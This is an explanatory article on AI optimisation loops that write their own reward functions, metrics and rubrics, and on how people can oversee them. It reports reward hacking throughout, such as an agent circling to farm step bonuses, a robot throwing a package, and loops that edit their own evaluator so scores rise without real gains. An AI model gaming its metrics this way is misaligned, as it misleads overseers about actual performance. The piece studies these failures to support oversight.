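# AI systems that design their own metrics and optimisation procedures, and how people can oversee them

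## The parts of an optimisation loop and who controls them

An optimisation loop is a cycle in which a system proposes candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. A candidate might be a program, the weights of a neural network, or the written instructions that a language model receives before it starts a task. For a long time, people wrote both the scoring rule and the search procedure, and the machine only carried out the search. In the last few years, language models have taken over more of the work, and some systems now write the scoring rule or rewrite the search procedure.

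Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, 74% of them from 2026. They point out that "better" has no meaning in such a system until somebody names an evaluator, the program, test suite, trained model or person that produces the score. They trace every failure in their catalogue to this dependence on an evaluator. So it matters a good deal who supplies the evaluator and who may change it afterwards.

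### The basic loop

```
current = starting_version
best    = evaluate(current)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = propose(current, past_results)
    score     = evaluate(candidate)
    if score > best:
        current, best = candidate, score
```

Suppose the aim is to improve a text summariser made up of a language model and a page of instructions. The first line loads the instructions a person wrote, and the second scores them as a baseline for later versions. In the `propose` step, another language model reads the current instructions and a handful of summaries that scored badly. Those summaries bury the main finding, so the model writes new instructions that ask for it in the first sentence. The `evaluate` step runs the new version on fifty articles and marks each summary against a rubric, a written list of criteria with a separate score for each. Here the criteria are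 whether the summary gives the main finding, avoids invented facts and stays under a hundred words. The new instructions average 0.71, compared with 0.68 for the old ones, so the `if` line replaces the old instructions and the next round starts from the new page. The optimiser is the part that proposes and selects, which is everything in the loop except `evaluate`.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, put the same cycle into one line:

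$$A_{t+1} = R(A_t, F(P(A_t)))$$

Here $A_t$ is the system in round $t$, $P$ generates a candidate, $F$ attaches feedback to it, and $R$ selects what to retain. $P$ works with whatever $R$ retained in the previous round, so a retained change to the code or instructions behind $P$ also changes how the loop generates later candidates.

The keep rule is easy to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent (a language model that acts through tools) that searches the web for papers from a given date range, but its requests keep failing. In one round it edits its own logging code to record the request parameters. The search still fails and the score doesn't change, but the new logs show a badly formatted date, which the agent can fix in the next round. A rule that keeps only changes that raise the score, like the one in the code above, would discard the logging change and the evidence needed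 for the fix. Other loops have looser rules. Some save new memories without testing them, while others archive past versions and build new versions from them, so a mediocre version can still lead to a good one.

### What a loop may change

Nothing in the code settles which parts the loop itself may touch. That is a design decision, and it covers five things:

- The candidate, here the summariser's instructions. Every loop changes this.
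- The reward function or metric, meaning the code or model that turns behaviour into a number. The summariser loop could add a penalty for long quotations, or double the weight on brevity.
- The grader, an evaluator that is itself a language model or an agent built on one. A loop can retrain it or rewrite its prompt. The metric fixes what counts as a good summary, while the grader decides whether a particular summary has it.
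- The search procedure: how many candidates to try, which past version to start from, what the proposing model gets to read.
- Tools and interfaces, that is, what the system can call, read and edit.

The last item limits what a loop can find at all. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, built a toy agent, with no neural network, that repairs small logic programs by setting each operator to AND, OR or XOR. The larger programs had seven operators. With permission to edit only the four in the bottom layer, the agent could reach $3^4 = 81$ different target programs. With permission to edit all seven, it could reach $3^7 = 2{,}187$. Under full permissions, learning from failed attempts cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10 but did not change which targets the agent could reach. Either broader permissions or better search could raise a benchmark score,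 so the score alone is not enough to determine which one changed.

Most published systems let the AI change one or two of the five parts and keep the rest fixed. The table draws on Zhou and colleagues, the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, Akhbari's *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), and *What Improves, Who Drives It* by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026).

| System | What the loop may edit | What stays fixed |
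|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (searches for algorithms) | A marked region of a program | The rest of the file; the user's scoring code |
| EvoX (searches for programs) | The program, and the strategy for selecting and varying candidates | The program that scores each task |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (a coding agent) | The agent's own code | The coding benchmarks; the outer search and acceptance rules |
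| Hyperagents | The code of the task agent and of the agent that improves it | Not necessarily open: evaluation and acceptance rules |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The model's weights, and with them its judgments of its own answers | The general training method |
| Who Grades the Grader | The evaluation metric | The reference cases that anchor it |

The Hyperagents row is worded carefully because, as Liu and colleagues warn, a system that can edit its improvement program cannot necessarily edit every surrounding evaluation or acceptance rule. They note that many systems that rewrite themselves keep the outer rules fixed. A few designs also allow changes to evaluation. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes agents and their evaluators together, and the agent in *Organon* (2026), a system for scientific discovery, may revise its search scheduling, choice of parents, internal evaluation,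 tools and memory. Any loop that may change its own optimiser or evaluator is an example of self-referential optimisation.

People can also keep control by reviewing changes or outcomes. Chen, Wang and Qu also sort systems into three types by who validates a change. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal drives the loop while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In the third, a fully closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers describe the second type. Readers can't tell much about who validates changes from the label "self-improving". *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any learning loop that repeatedly builds on its own results without ongoing human annotation or correction, even if a separate verifier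 or reward model does all the scoring.

### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

The target is what people want from the system. For the summariser, it might be that a hurried reader understands the article correctly. Nobody can measure that directly for every candidate in every round, so the loop uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the rubric score. Akhbari calls the difference between the target and the proxy the proxy-quality gap, and treats the true quality as impossible to compute in practice.

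Proxies usually begin as sensible choices. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the target under some baseline behaviour. In its traffic example, the target is commute time and the proxy is average speed, which looks like a fair substitute because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. But the policy that maximised the proxy did worse on the target than typical human driving, because the correlation depended on how people normally drive and nothing kept the optimised policy close to that behaviour.

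Reward hacking, or metric gaming, means raising the proxy without serving the target. The summariser might earn the point by opening every text with "The main finding is", whether or not the main finding follows. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified when it fails to rank outputs as the target would. Some formal definitions of reward hacking also require that the target get worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes the typical curve, in which proxy and true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses, sometimes suddenly, as the proxy keeps rising. This does not always happen. In earlier experiments that the paper discusses, Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

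This general observation is called Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, through a rewording by Keith Hoskin, to the version that Marilyn Strathern made popular: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means the proxy people aim at, not what they ultimately want. A measure can fail in this way without anyone intending to cheat. As Akhbari notes, the more candidates a search ranks, the more likely it is that the winner's score overstates its quality.

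### How far different signals can be trusted

Some proxies are much harder to game than others, and Chen, Wang and Qu rank them. Formal proof checkers rank highest. They are sound by construction, so a loop can run indefinitely without accepting a false proof. Executed tests are next. They are reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges rank third, and include language models that grade answers and reward models, which learn to predict what people prefer. These are only as good as their competence, and an optimiser can learn to exploit their errors. The model's own confidence, or its agreement with itself across several attempts, ranks lowest and is the easiest signal to obtain and to game.

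Stronger signals cover fewer tasks. A proof checker can't evaluate a news summary. A test can enforce the hundred-word limit, but assessing whether the summary is fair to the article takes a learned judge or a person. As a result, many loops have weak signals on the tasks where people would most like help.

Chen, Wang and Qu find that demonstrated improvement tends to be stronger where the signal ranks higher. FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve, which found faster matrix-multiplication routines, both score their candidates by running code. For the lowest-ranked signal, they cite the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside feedback. Informational change fell by 55% over the rounds, so the models were mostly rewording themselves. Adding a single verification step in the third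 round made informational change rise again.

Chen, Wang and Qu call this link "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law", and the caution seems right. The papers they surveyed are a sample drawn from search queries and sorted into categories by keyword rules and a single annotator. Experiments are also quick and cheap on tasks with good checkers. Chen, Wang and Qu suggest this as one reason why so much of the literature covers such tasks, so part of the pattern may reflect where researchers have put in the most work. A high rank also does not guarantee good results. In one coding study they cite, the success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes to near zero, even though the reward was a checkable pass or fail.

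The ranking also takes the target as given. A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that anyone needed the theorem.

### When the measure changes too

With a fixed evaluator, a rising score at least keeps its meaning. The rubric may be a poor proxy, but 0.71 and 0.68 are on the same scale. Once the loop may also edit the evaluator, the scale itself moves, and a rising score no longer shows by itself that anything improved. Suppose the summariser loop rewrites its rubric between rounds and the average goes from 0.68 to 0.80. Writing $s(\text{system}, \text{rubric})$ for the score, the gain splits exactly into two parts:

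$$s(\text{new},\text{new}) - s(\text{old},\text{old}) = [s(\text{new},\text{new}) - s(\text{old},\text{new})] + [s(\text{old},\text{new}) - s(\text{old},\text{old})]$$

The first bracket is the change in the summariser and the second is the change in the rubric. If the old summariser scores 0.79 under the new rubric, then 0.11 of the 0.12 gain came from an easier test. People can check this by rerunning the old summariser once, provided someone kept it. But the first bracket is only as reliable as the new rubric. If the loop has dropped the rubric's item on invented facts, a summariser that invents more of them can still show a gain. To catch that, people need something the loop cannot edit, such as an anchor, which is a fixed set of human labels or objective answers they use to score the evaluator itself.

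Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, want changes to the evaluator recorded as part of the system's configuration. They add that if a loop revises its evaluator using outputs that the same evaluator selected earlier, each round may reinforce the evaluator's blind spots.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which is based on a full reading of 114 studies of self-improving systems, cites an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on a hidden check stayed flat. Of the 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, 60% report a test on tasks not used to select changes. In a smaller random sample that a human reader coded independently, the figure was 45%. There is less evidence about the optimiser. Twenty-six of the studies claim that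 the improvement procedure itself got better, but only four of those compare an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget.

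## Reward functions, metrics and rubrics written by language models

In the simplest loop where AI designs the measure, a language model writes the measure and a separate process optimises against it. Researchers first made this work in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its actions, to collect more reward. Writing the reward function by hand is slow and error-prone. An untrained robot that earns a reward only for finishing the task may never earn one, and so has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add bonuses for partial progress, which is called reward shaping, but the agent may then learn to collect the bonuses without finishing the task.

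### Eureka

*Eureka* (2023) introduced a system of the same name that gives this job to a language model. People supply a task description in plain language, the source code of the simulated environment, and a fitness function, which is a program that scores how well a trained policy does the task. The system then repeats four steps:

1. The language model reads the description and the code, and writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. The code shows it which quantities a reward can use, such as joint angles or the distance to a target.
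2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each program.
3. The fitness function scores the policies, and the system keeps the program behind the best one.
4. The system turns the training statistics into text and adds them to the prompt for the next batch. The statistics cover each component of the reward separately, so they might show that a balance bonus reached its maximum early while the bonus for speed stayed near zero.

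The system writes a batch of reward programs because a single program often fails to run or trains a poor policy. On 29 simulated environments with ten kinds of robot body, the generated rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

That was a strong result for 2023, but people still had to define success, as Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) object in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Eureka's inner loop maximises the generated reward, and its outer loop searches for rewards whose policies score highly on a fitness function written by a person. Writing that function is easy for some tasks, such as making a simulated ant run forward as fast as possible, where average forward speed will do. It's much harder for a task like pushing a box gently.

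Cardenoso and Caarls tried to do without a human-written fitness function. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and the objective. One language model proposes ways to measure performance, and another turns them into code. The system repeats this to build three analysers, which vote on the best reward function in each round. The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. LEARN-Opt's best reward function from the ten runs matched or beat Eureka's best on most tasks, and did far better at opening a cabinet door. But the average reward function from either system did worse than the simulator's original one on all five tasks.

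The result therefore depends on picking the best of ten runs, which Cardenoso and Caarls did using metrics they had written themselves. LEARN-Opt can choose among candidates within a run without a human-written metric, but someone who had no such metric would still need a way to identify the best run.

### A reward that pays for walking in circles

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why generated rewards go wrong. One of its main tests is DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The environment gives a reward only for reaching the goal, and without reward shaping, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes.

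In one run, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function that gave an agent 0.02 for every forward step. The trained agent walked in circles, collecting a high reward but solving the task only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The reward function looks harmless because an agent has to move to get anywhere.

A worked example shows why. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, that an episode lasts at most 600 steps, and that a competent agent needs 40 steps, 25 of them forward. Suppose also that an agent walking in circles spends two-thirds of its steps going forward and the rest turning. Only the 0.02 and the discount in the last row come from the experiment, where the training algorithm multiplies rewards by 0.99 for every step of delay.

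| | Solves the task | Walks in circles |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the episode | 40 | 600 |
| Forward steps | 25 | 400 |
| Step bonuses | 0.50 | 8.00 |
| Goal reward | 1.00 | 0 |
| Total | 1.50 | 8.00 |
| Total after discounting | about 1.09 | about 1.33 |

Discounting greatly narrows the gap, but walking in circles still earns more reward. It is also much easier to discover, because an untrained agent gets the step bonus almost at once but may need thousands of attempts to reach the goal by chance.

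The usual repair is to pay for each milestone once. If the reward function gives 0.2 for the first time the agent picks up the key and 0.25 for the first time it opens the door, the competent agent earns 1.45 and the agent walking in circles earns nothing. There is also a form of shaping with a mathematical guarantee. The engineer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, for instance higher values closer to the goal, and pays the bonus

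$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Added up over an episode with discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, so a walk that returns to its starting point brings no net gain (as long as the potentials aren't negative). Bonuses of this form don't change which policy is best. The rewards that language models wrote in these experiments don't generally have this form, so they carry no such guarantee.

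Wang and colleagues diagnose faults in a reward function written by a language model, then have the model revise it. They train a policy for 500 episodes and apply simple rules to the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, the system warns the model about possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. The model then gets its old code, the training figures and the warning, and writes a new version, up to three times. In one run, the first version gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key, so holding it for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The model removed that bonus in the next version, and success in the short training runs rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%. Full training with the final version reached 99% success.

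Over ten runs on DoorKey-8×8, rewards written in a single attempt gave 58.3% success and repaired rewards gave 97.6%. On KeyCorridor, another task with a key and a locked door, single attempts gave 31.2% and repaired rewards gave 86.7%. Rewards written by people gave 100% on DoorKey-8×8 and 29.2% on KeyCorridor.

It is less clear that the diagnosis itself caused the improvement. The repair prompt also contained a general list of common mistakes, such as "do NOT add per-step bonuses". With that list and the raw training figures, but no specific warnings, the model still reached 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. With the figures alone, it reached 68.6% and 11.5%. Wang and colleagues then put the same advice into the prompt for the first attempt and compared three language models on the two tasks. Repair raised the average in five of the six combinations of model and task, by up to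 15.7 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the gain probably came from telling the model about reward flooding before it wrote anything.

The warnings can also do harm. Simulated running tasks have no point at which the robot has "succeeded", so the software recorded a success rate of zero. Because rewards on these tasks can reach about 2,000, the rule for reward hacking fired in every round, and the language model kept deleting parts of the reward that worked. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, this procedure reached an average return of 525, compared with 882 for the simulator's default reward with the same number of training episodes. Removing the faulty rule stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance. Like Eureka, the repair procedure needs someone to supply a sensible measure of success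 for the task.

### Looking at behaviour as well as statistics

A success rate doesn't show whether a robot completed a task in the way it was told to. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot told to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. A policy trained on a Eureka reward threw the package to the target instead, and the statistics still looked fine because the package arrived.

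The Reward Design Agent adds video feedback to reward design. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward programs with one component for each. After policies are trained with these rewards, the model uses recordings of each policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The system picks the reward with the highest average visual score, and the model revises both the subtasks and the code.

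In one round on the package task, the robot leaned on the box with its torso and moved it that way. The model gave the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" a score of 0.5 because the hand contact was weak. It then changed the reward for forward motion to

$$r_{\text{forward}} = r_{\text{raw}} \times \min(\text{left contact}, \text{right contact}).$$

If either hand leaves the box, the product falls to zero, so the robot no longer gets any reward for moving the box by leaning. The robot got the package to the target early in the run, when its behaviour scored only 0.30 for matching the instruction. That score later rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

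Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 for instruction-following, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. The gap in instruction-following was smaller on twelve shorter tabletop tasks, 0.95 against 0.87, which makes sense because there are fewer odd ways to do something like put a cube on a shelf. In a separate test on two tasks, Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time. The video analysis produced most of the gain in instruction-following, from 0.35 to 0.82.

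The main weakness is that the comparison relies on scores from language models and includes no human ratings. GPT-5 chose the rewards during the search and GPT-4.1 rated the final policies, each from videos. Both models come from OpenAI and may miss the same flaws, so part of the measured gain could reflect a shared standard for good pushing. The method also replaces Eureka's coded fitness function with a learned judge that watches video. This judge can detect that a package was thrown, but it is generally easier to fool than a program that checks coordinates.

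### Fitting a metric to human ratings

Developers usually have no simulator or coded test of success for open-ended text, but they often have a small set of human reactions, such as thumbs up and thumbs down. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns these reactions into a metric.

The system first prompts a language model to generate candidate metrics for the task, 17 by default. Most are prompts for a grader that scores one criterion ("does the description mention the material?") or applies a short rubric. The system adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics from language research, each with a written description, and searches the combined set for the 30 that seem most relevant. It runs all 30 on the texts that people have rated and fits weights so that the combination predicts the ratings. It then keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits the weights again and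 produces a report that shows them.

Thirty metrics and perhaps eighty ratings are a poor fit for ordinary regression, especially when many of the metrics measure nearly the same thing. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares instead. With $X$ as the table of standardised metric scores and $y$ as the human ratings, it looks for the weights $w$ of length 1 that maximise

$$\text{cov}(Xw,\, y)^2.$$

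The solution weights each metric in proportion to its covariance with the ratings. Suppose three metrics for the news summariser have covariances of 0.6 (gives the main finding), 0.3 (avoids invented facts) and −0.2 (reads smoothly). Dividing each by 0.7, the square root of the sum of their squares, gives weights of 0.86, 0.43 and −0.29. The system would then drop the third metric if a language model had written it, because a generated metric should go up when quality does. An existing metric can keep a negative weight, since a measure such as text length can sensibly count against a summary.

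Ryan and colleagues measured agreement between the metric and people with Kendall's τ, which is the share of text pairs that the two rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means that they agree on 70% of pairs. The table compares the results with Qwen3-32B as the grader to those of the same model given just the original instructions for human raters.

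| What people rated | Plain grader | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code suggestions, accepted or rejected | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The gains are clear in some rows and small in others, and the travel-plan figures are very noisy because the dataset has only 72 plans. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, AutoMetrics scored −0.03 on travel plans, worse than the plain grader's 0.20. Even the best figure, 0.38, means disagreement on about three pairs in ten. More encouragingly, AutoMetrics needed only about 80 ratings to reach its full performance on the three datasets large enough to test.

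Ryan and colleagues tested whether a loop can safely optimise against such a metric, using an airline customer-service agent in a simulated test with objectively checkable outcomes. The unoptimised agent solved 60% of 25 test tasks. Optimising its prompt against the real outcome raised this to 68%, and optimising against AutoMetrics raised it to 72%, with overlapping margins of error. The fitted metric therefore did as well as the true signal here. However, they had fitted it to that same signal, on 200 attempts at 25 training tasks, so the result shows what happens when the ratings are accurate. Two of the five selected metrics had to be removed because their weights were negative. Ryan and colleagues suspect that with so few distinct tasks, metrics begin to fit quirks of the data, and they recommend that someone who knows the field check the list.

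Another reason for caution is that the correlations come from texts that nobody had optimised against the metric. Like the correlation in the traffic example, they may weaken once a search starts optimising for the metric.

### Rubrics that models write

A rubric states the standard explicitly, so people can read and dispute it. Expert rubrics are expensive, so researchers have tried to generate them automatically. *RubricHub* (2026) sorts the methods by the source of the criteria: a model's own ideas about the task, documents written by people, or pairs of answers where one is known to be better. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses such pairs. A model compares the preferred answer with the rejected one and writes criteria that would explain the choice. The system then discards any rubric that doesn't reproduce the preference.

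*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rubrics without using preference labels. The system drafts several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a set of sample answers, adds criteria for flaws that the draft missed, and removes criteria that are shallow or irrelevant. It also checks how many sample answers pass each criterion, since a criterion such as "responds in English" can't help rank the answers if they all pass it.

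In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) generate rubrics for agents that follow written work procedures, then revise them as records of real runs reveal failures. A model proposes a small edit, and the system accepts it only if the new rubric does better on runs that the model never saw. The model may not delete critical steps. Revision raised the rubrics' coverage of the key points in a human reference from 71.6% to 83.7%. It also raised agreement with the reference on which runs to keep as training examples from 82% to 96%.

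It's surprisingly hard to say whether a generated rubric is any good. Researchers have used several tests:

- **Similarity to an expert's rubric.** *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written without examples shared little wording with human ones and were only moderately similar in a language model's judgment. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions helped. But two good rubrics can differ a lot in wording, so this test says little about the scores they produce.
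- **Agreement in scores.** Tkachenko and colleagues scored the same answers with generated and expert rubrics. On five benchmarks, theirs agreed with the expert scores 9% better than the best competing method.
- **Picking the better answer.** *RubricBench* (2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers with expert rubrics. Its creators favoured pairs in which surface features such as length or formatting point to the worse answer, so a rubric that rewards polish will fail.
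- **Results of training.** Tkachenko and colleagues trained a model on health questions with their rubrics as the reward. It scored 4.5% better than one trained with the strongest competing generated rubrics.

The training test is closest to what a loop needs, but it also takes the most resources. Even a good rubric needs a competent grader to apply it.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a general tool for that second job. In its experiments, people or existing datasets supplied the rubrics, and a language model judged each criterion in a separate call so that its judgement of one would not affect the others. The tool adds the weights of the positive criteria that the text meets, subtracts penalties, and divides by the total of the positive weights. If a summary gives the main finding (weight 3), fails to stay within the word limit (weight 1, not earned) and contains an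 invented fact (penalty 2), it scores $(3 - 2)/4 = 0.25$.

The errors varied widely by criterion. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On graded scales such as helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time but was usually within one step. It caught 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long, so a loop that used this grader to discourage padding would fail to penalise most padded answers. Changing the grader made more difference than changing any other setting. In a follow-up test, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60% of all labels and Llama 3.1 8B matched 19%.

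Rubric scores can still guide improvement. Rao and Callison-Burch started with a one-line instruction for reviewing scientific papers and asked a model to rewrite it using the criteria that the resulting reviews had failed. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, about the same as the 0.82 for an expert's instructions. With a different grader and fresh reviews, it rose from 0.58 to 0.74, while the expert's instructions scored 0.78. The rewritten instruction therefore beat the one-line version in both tests, but whether it matched the expert's depended on the grader. When they used rubric scores as a training reward, the gain was 0.039 with the grader used in training and 0.023 with another, too small to distinguish from chance. They describe it as an open problem to check that criteria measure what they are meant to measure.

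### Testing a metric on damaged texts

All of these tests need human labels somewhere. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, propose a cheaper one. They take a text that is known to be good and ask a language model to damage its meaning by a set amount, from level 0, a harmless paraphrase, to level 5, severe invention. A useful metric should give lower scores to the more damaged versions. For metric $i$, with scores $s_i$ and damage levels $l$, the test result is the rank correlation

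$$r^i_{\text{syn}} = \rho(s_i, -l).$$

The minus sign is there because more damage means lower quality. To find out whether this can stand in for human ratings, Eigler and colleagues also computed each metric's correlation with real human judgments, $r^i_{\text{hum}}$, and compared the two rankings of metrics. They call the result the meta-correlation:

$$\text{MC} = \rho(r_{\text{hum}}, r_{\text{syn}}).$$

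If it is close to 1, damaged texts and human raters favour the same metrics.

On Czech and Slovak question answering it reached about 0.96. For summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model damaged the text and whether its prompt included examples. For translation from English to Czech it stayed between 0.28 and 0.49. For translation from Czech to Ukrainian it reached up to 0.95, but this is partly an artefact, because one family of metrics discards Cyrillic letters by default. That family fails completely on Ukrainian, so both methods easily rank it last.

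So nobody knows in advance whether the shortcut will work on a new task, and Eigler and colleagues accept that finding out may still require a small set of human labels. They also warn against using the same model to damage the texts and to grade them.

Noticing damage is also easier than ranking decent texts. Ryan and colleagues ran a similar check on AutoMetrics, and it gave worse scores to deliberately degraded outputs in 81–98% of cases, though its τ with human ratings never exceeded 0.38. An optimiser mostly chooses between outputs that are all fairly good, and it may introduce faults that the damage instructions didn't cover. Passing the damaged-text test is therefore fairly weak evidence that a loop can optimise against a metric, although a metric that fails is clearly unsuitable.

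### When people's criteria shift

People's criteria may change as they grade a language model's outputs, whereas fitting a metric to their judgment assumes that it stays the same. In a 2024 study, *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shreya Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that asks people to grade some outputs, proposes evaluation criteria, and lets people refine them. The nine industry practitioners who tried it needed criteria in order to grade, but they worked out their criteria by grading. They added criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

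Nine people is a small sample, and the study doesn't show how large the effect is on other tasks. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for a metric fitted only once. If a rater becomes stricter about invented facts halfway through eighty summaries, the regression blends two standards into a single set of weights. Some of the apparent noise in the ratings may come from the rater learning. An easy check is to mix some of the first summaries back in at the end and see whether they get the same ratings.

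Drift also complicates the design of rubric tests. In *RubricBench*, experts wrote the rubrics from the instructions alone, so that the answers could not influence the criteria. This prevents one kind of bias, but the experts could not add criteria for faults they would recognise only on seeing them in an answer.

Optimisation makes this worse because it produces outputs unlike the ones that people rated. Suppose none of the eighty summaries that people rated opened with "The main finding is". If that opening happens to score well, the optimiser may end up using it in every summary, and readers may come to dislike it without the fitted weights reflecting that. The remedy is to collect new ratings on the optimised outputs and fit the metric again. This is practical at about eighty ratings per round, but it changes the objective during the search, so the old candidates need to be rescored too.

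## Objectives that change during the search

Refitting a metric to new ratings changes the objective partway through a search. Some systems examine what the search has produced after each round and decide again what to optimise. Most of these systems work on scientific problems such as drug design, where people often can't list everything they want from a molecule until they have seen some bad ones.

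### The case for revising objectives

One argument for changing objectives during a search is that the search will exploit a fixed proxy, often in ways people can't predict. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*. They trained an agent to design equipment for separating butanol from water and rewarded it only for the purity of the products. One design separated the liquids fully but included units that did nothing for the separation, because the reward did not account for their cost. With cost among the objectives, the designs became cheaper and the products stayed close to fully pure. Cost is an obvious objective to add once someone has looked at the designs.

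The other argument is that researchers seldom know the right goals at the start. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Intelligence for Scientific Discovery*, note that searches in open-ended fields often begin before anyone has fully defined the objectives. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a system for research in machine-learning theory, argues that no short-term score can capture novelty, correctness and long-run scientific value, partly because the importance of a result may become clear only years later.

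When the metric is fixed, people also have to keep checking it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that could change how a model was trained but not how it was evaluated. The researchers showed the agent several metrics, explained why each one mattered to users, and checked the results between runs. This reduced what they call metric fixation, but by design the agent never assessed whether it was optimising the right metric. They concluded that the system could not run without people.

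A loop that revises its objective needs evidence that the old one was wrong. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, proposes a slow outer control layer that revises objectives when proxies stop tracking real progress, and wants physical measurements to correct the evaluators. One of his examples is protein design, where structure-prediction software screens the candidates. Many designs that pass this screening fail in the laboratory, and a loop that uses only the software's predictions cannot detect those failures. The two systems below revise their objectives without laboratory feedback. One relies on a language model's inspection of the candidates, and the other relies on agreement between many objectives.

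### SAGA's outer loop

The system that Du and colleagues built is called SAGA. A person gives it a goal in plain language, some background, and optionally a few objectives to start with. For antibiotics, the starting objectives were high predicted activity against bacteria, low predicted toxicity, novelty, the absence of structures found in known antibiotics, and similarity to compounds that suppliers sell. SAGA then repeats four steps:

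1. The planner, a language model, reads the goal and the latest analysis and lists the objectives for this round. Each has a description, a direction (maximise or minimise) and optionally a weight.
2. The implementer turns each objective into a scoring program. It reuses an existing program if one fits. Otherwise it searches the web for a suitable method, writes the code and tests it. If it can't find a reliable way to compute an objective, the planner has to revise the list.
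3. The optimiser searches for candidates that score well. For antibiotics, a language model combines and alters molecules, and the software multiplies the separate scores together, so a molecule that scores near zero on one objective can't make up for it on the others.
4. The analyser, a language model that can also run code, studies the score trends and the candidates themselves. It reports problems, recommends changes and decides whether to stop.

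SAGA's optimiser runs an ordinary search with fixed objectives, and the other three steps form an outer loop around it. The objectives change only between rounds, so scores within a round stay comparable. At the end, another agent can reassess the candidates from every round against the original goal, including those found under objectives that SAGA later dropped.

In one fully automatic run, the system added an objective after the first round. Average predicted activity had risen from 0.0008 to 0.105, but the analyser reported that drug-likeness, a standard score based on properties such as size and solubility, had fallen by 0.054, and that more active molecules tended to be less drug-like. It also found that 80% of the highly active molecules contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings, two chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. The planner therefore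 requested a measure of metabolic stability. The resulting program starts at 1 and subtracts 0.15 for each primary amine, 0.12 for each morpholine ring, 0.18 for each unprotected phenol and 0.10 for each aldehyde or ketone of a certain kind, with a minimum of 0. A molecule with one primary amine and one morpholine ring scores 0.73, which cuts its total by 27% because the optimiser multiplies the scores.

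An expert later confirmed that the new objective was correct. It is still a fairly crude proxy, because it counts fragments on a short list and doesn't measure how fast anything breaks down. A later search could satisfy it with an unstable group that isn't on the list, and the analyser would then have to detect that too.

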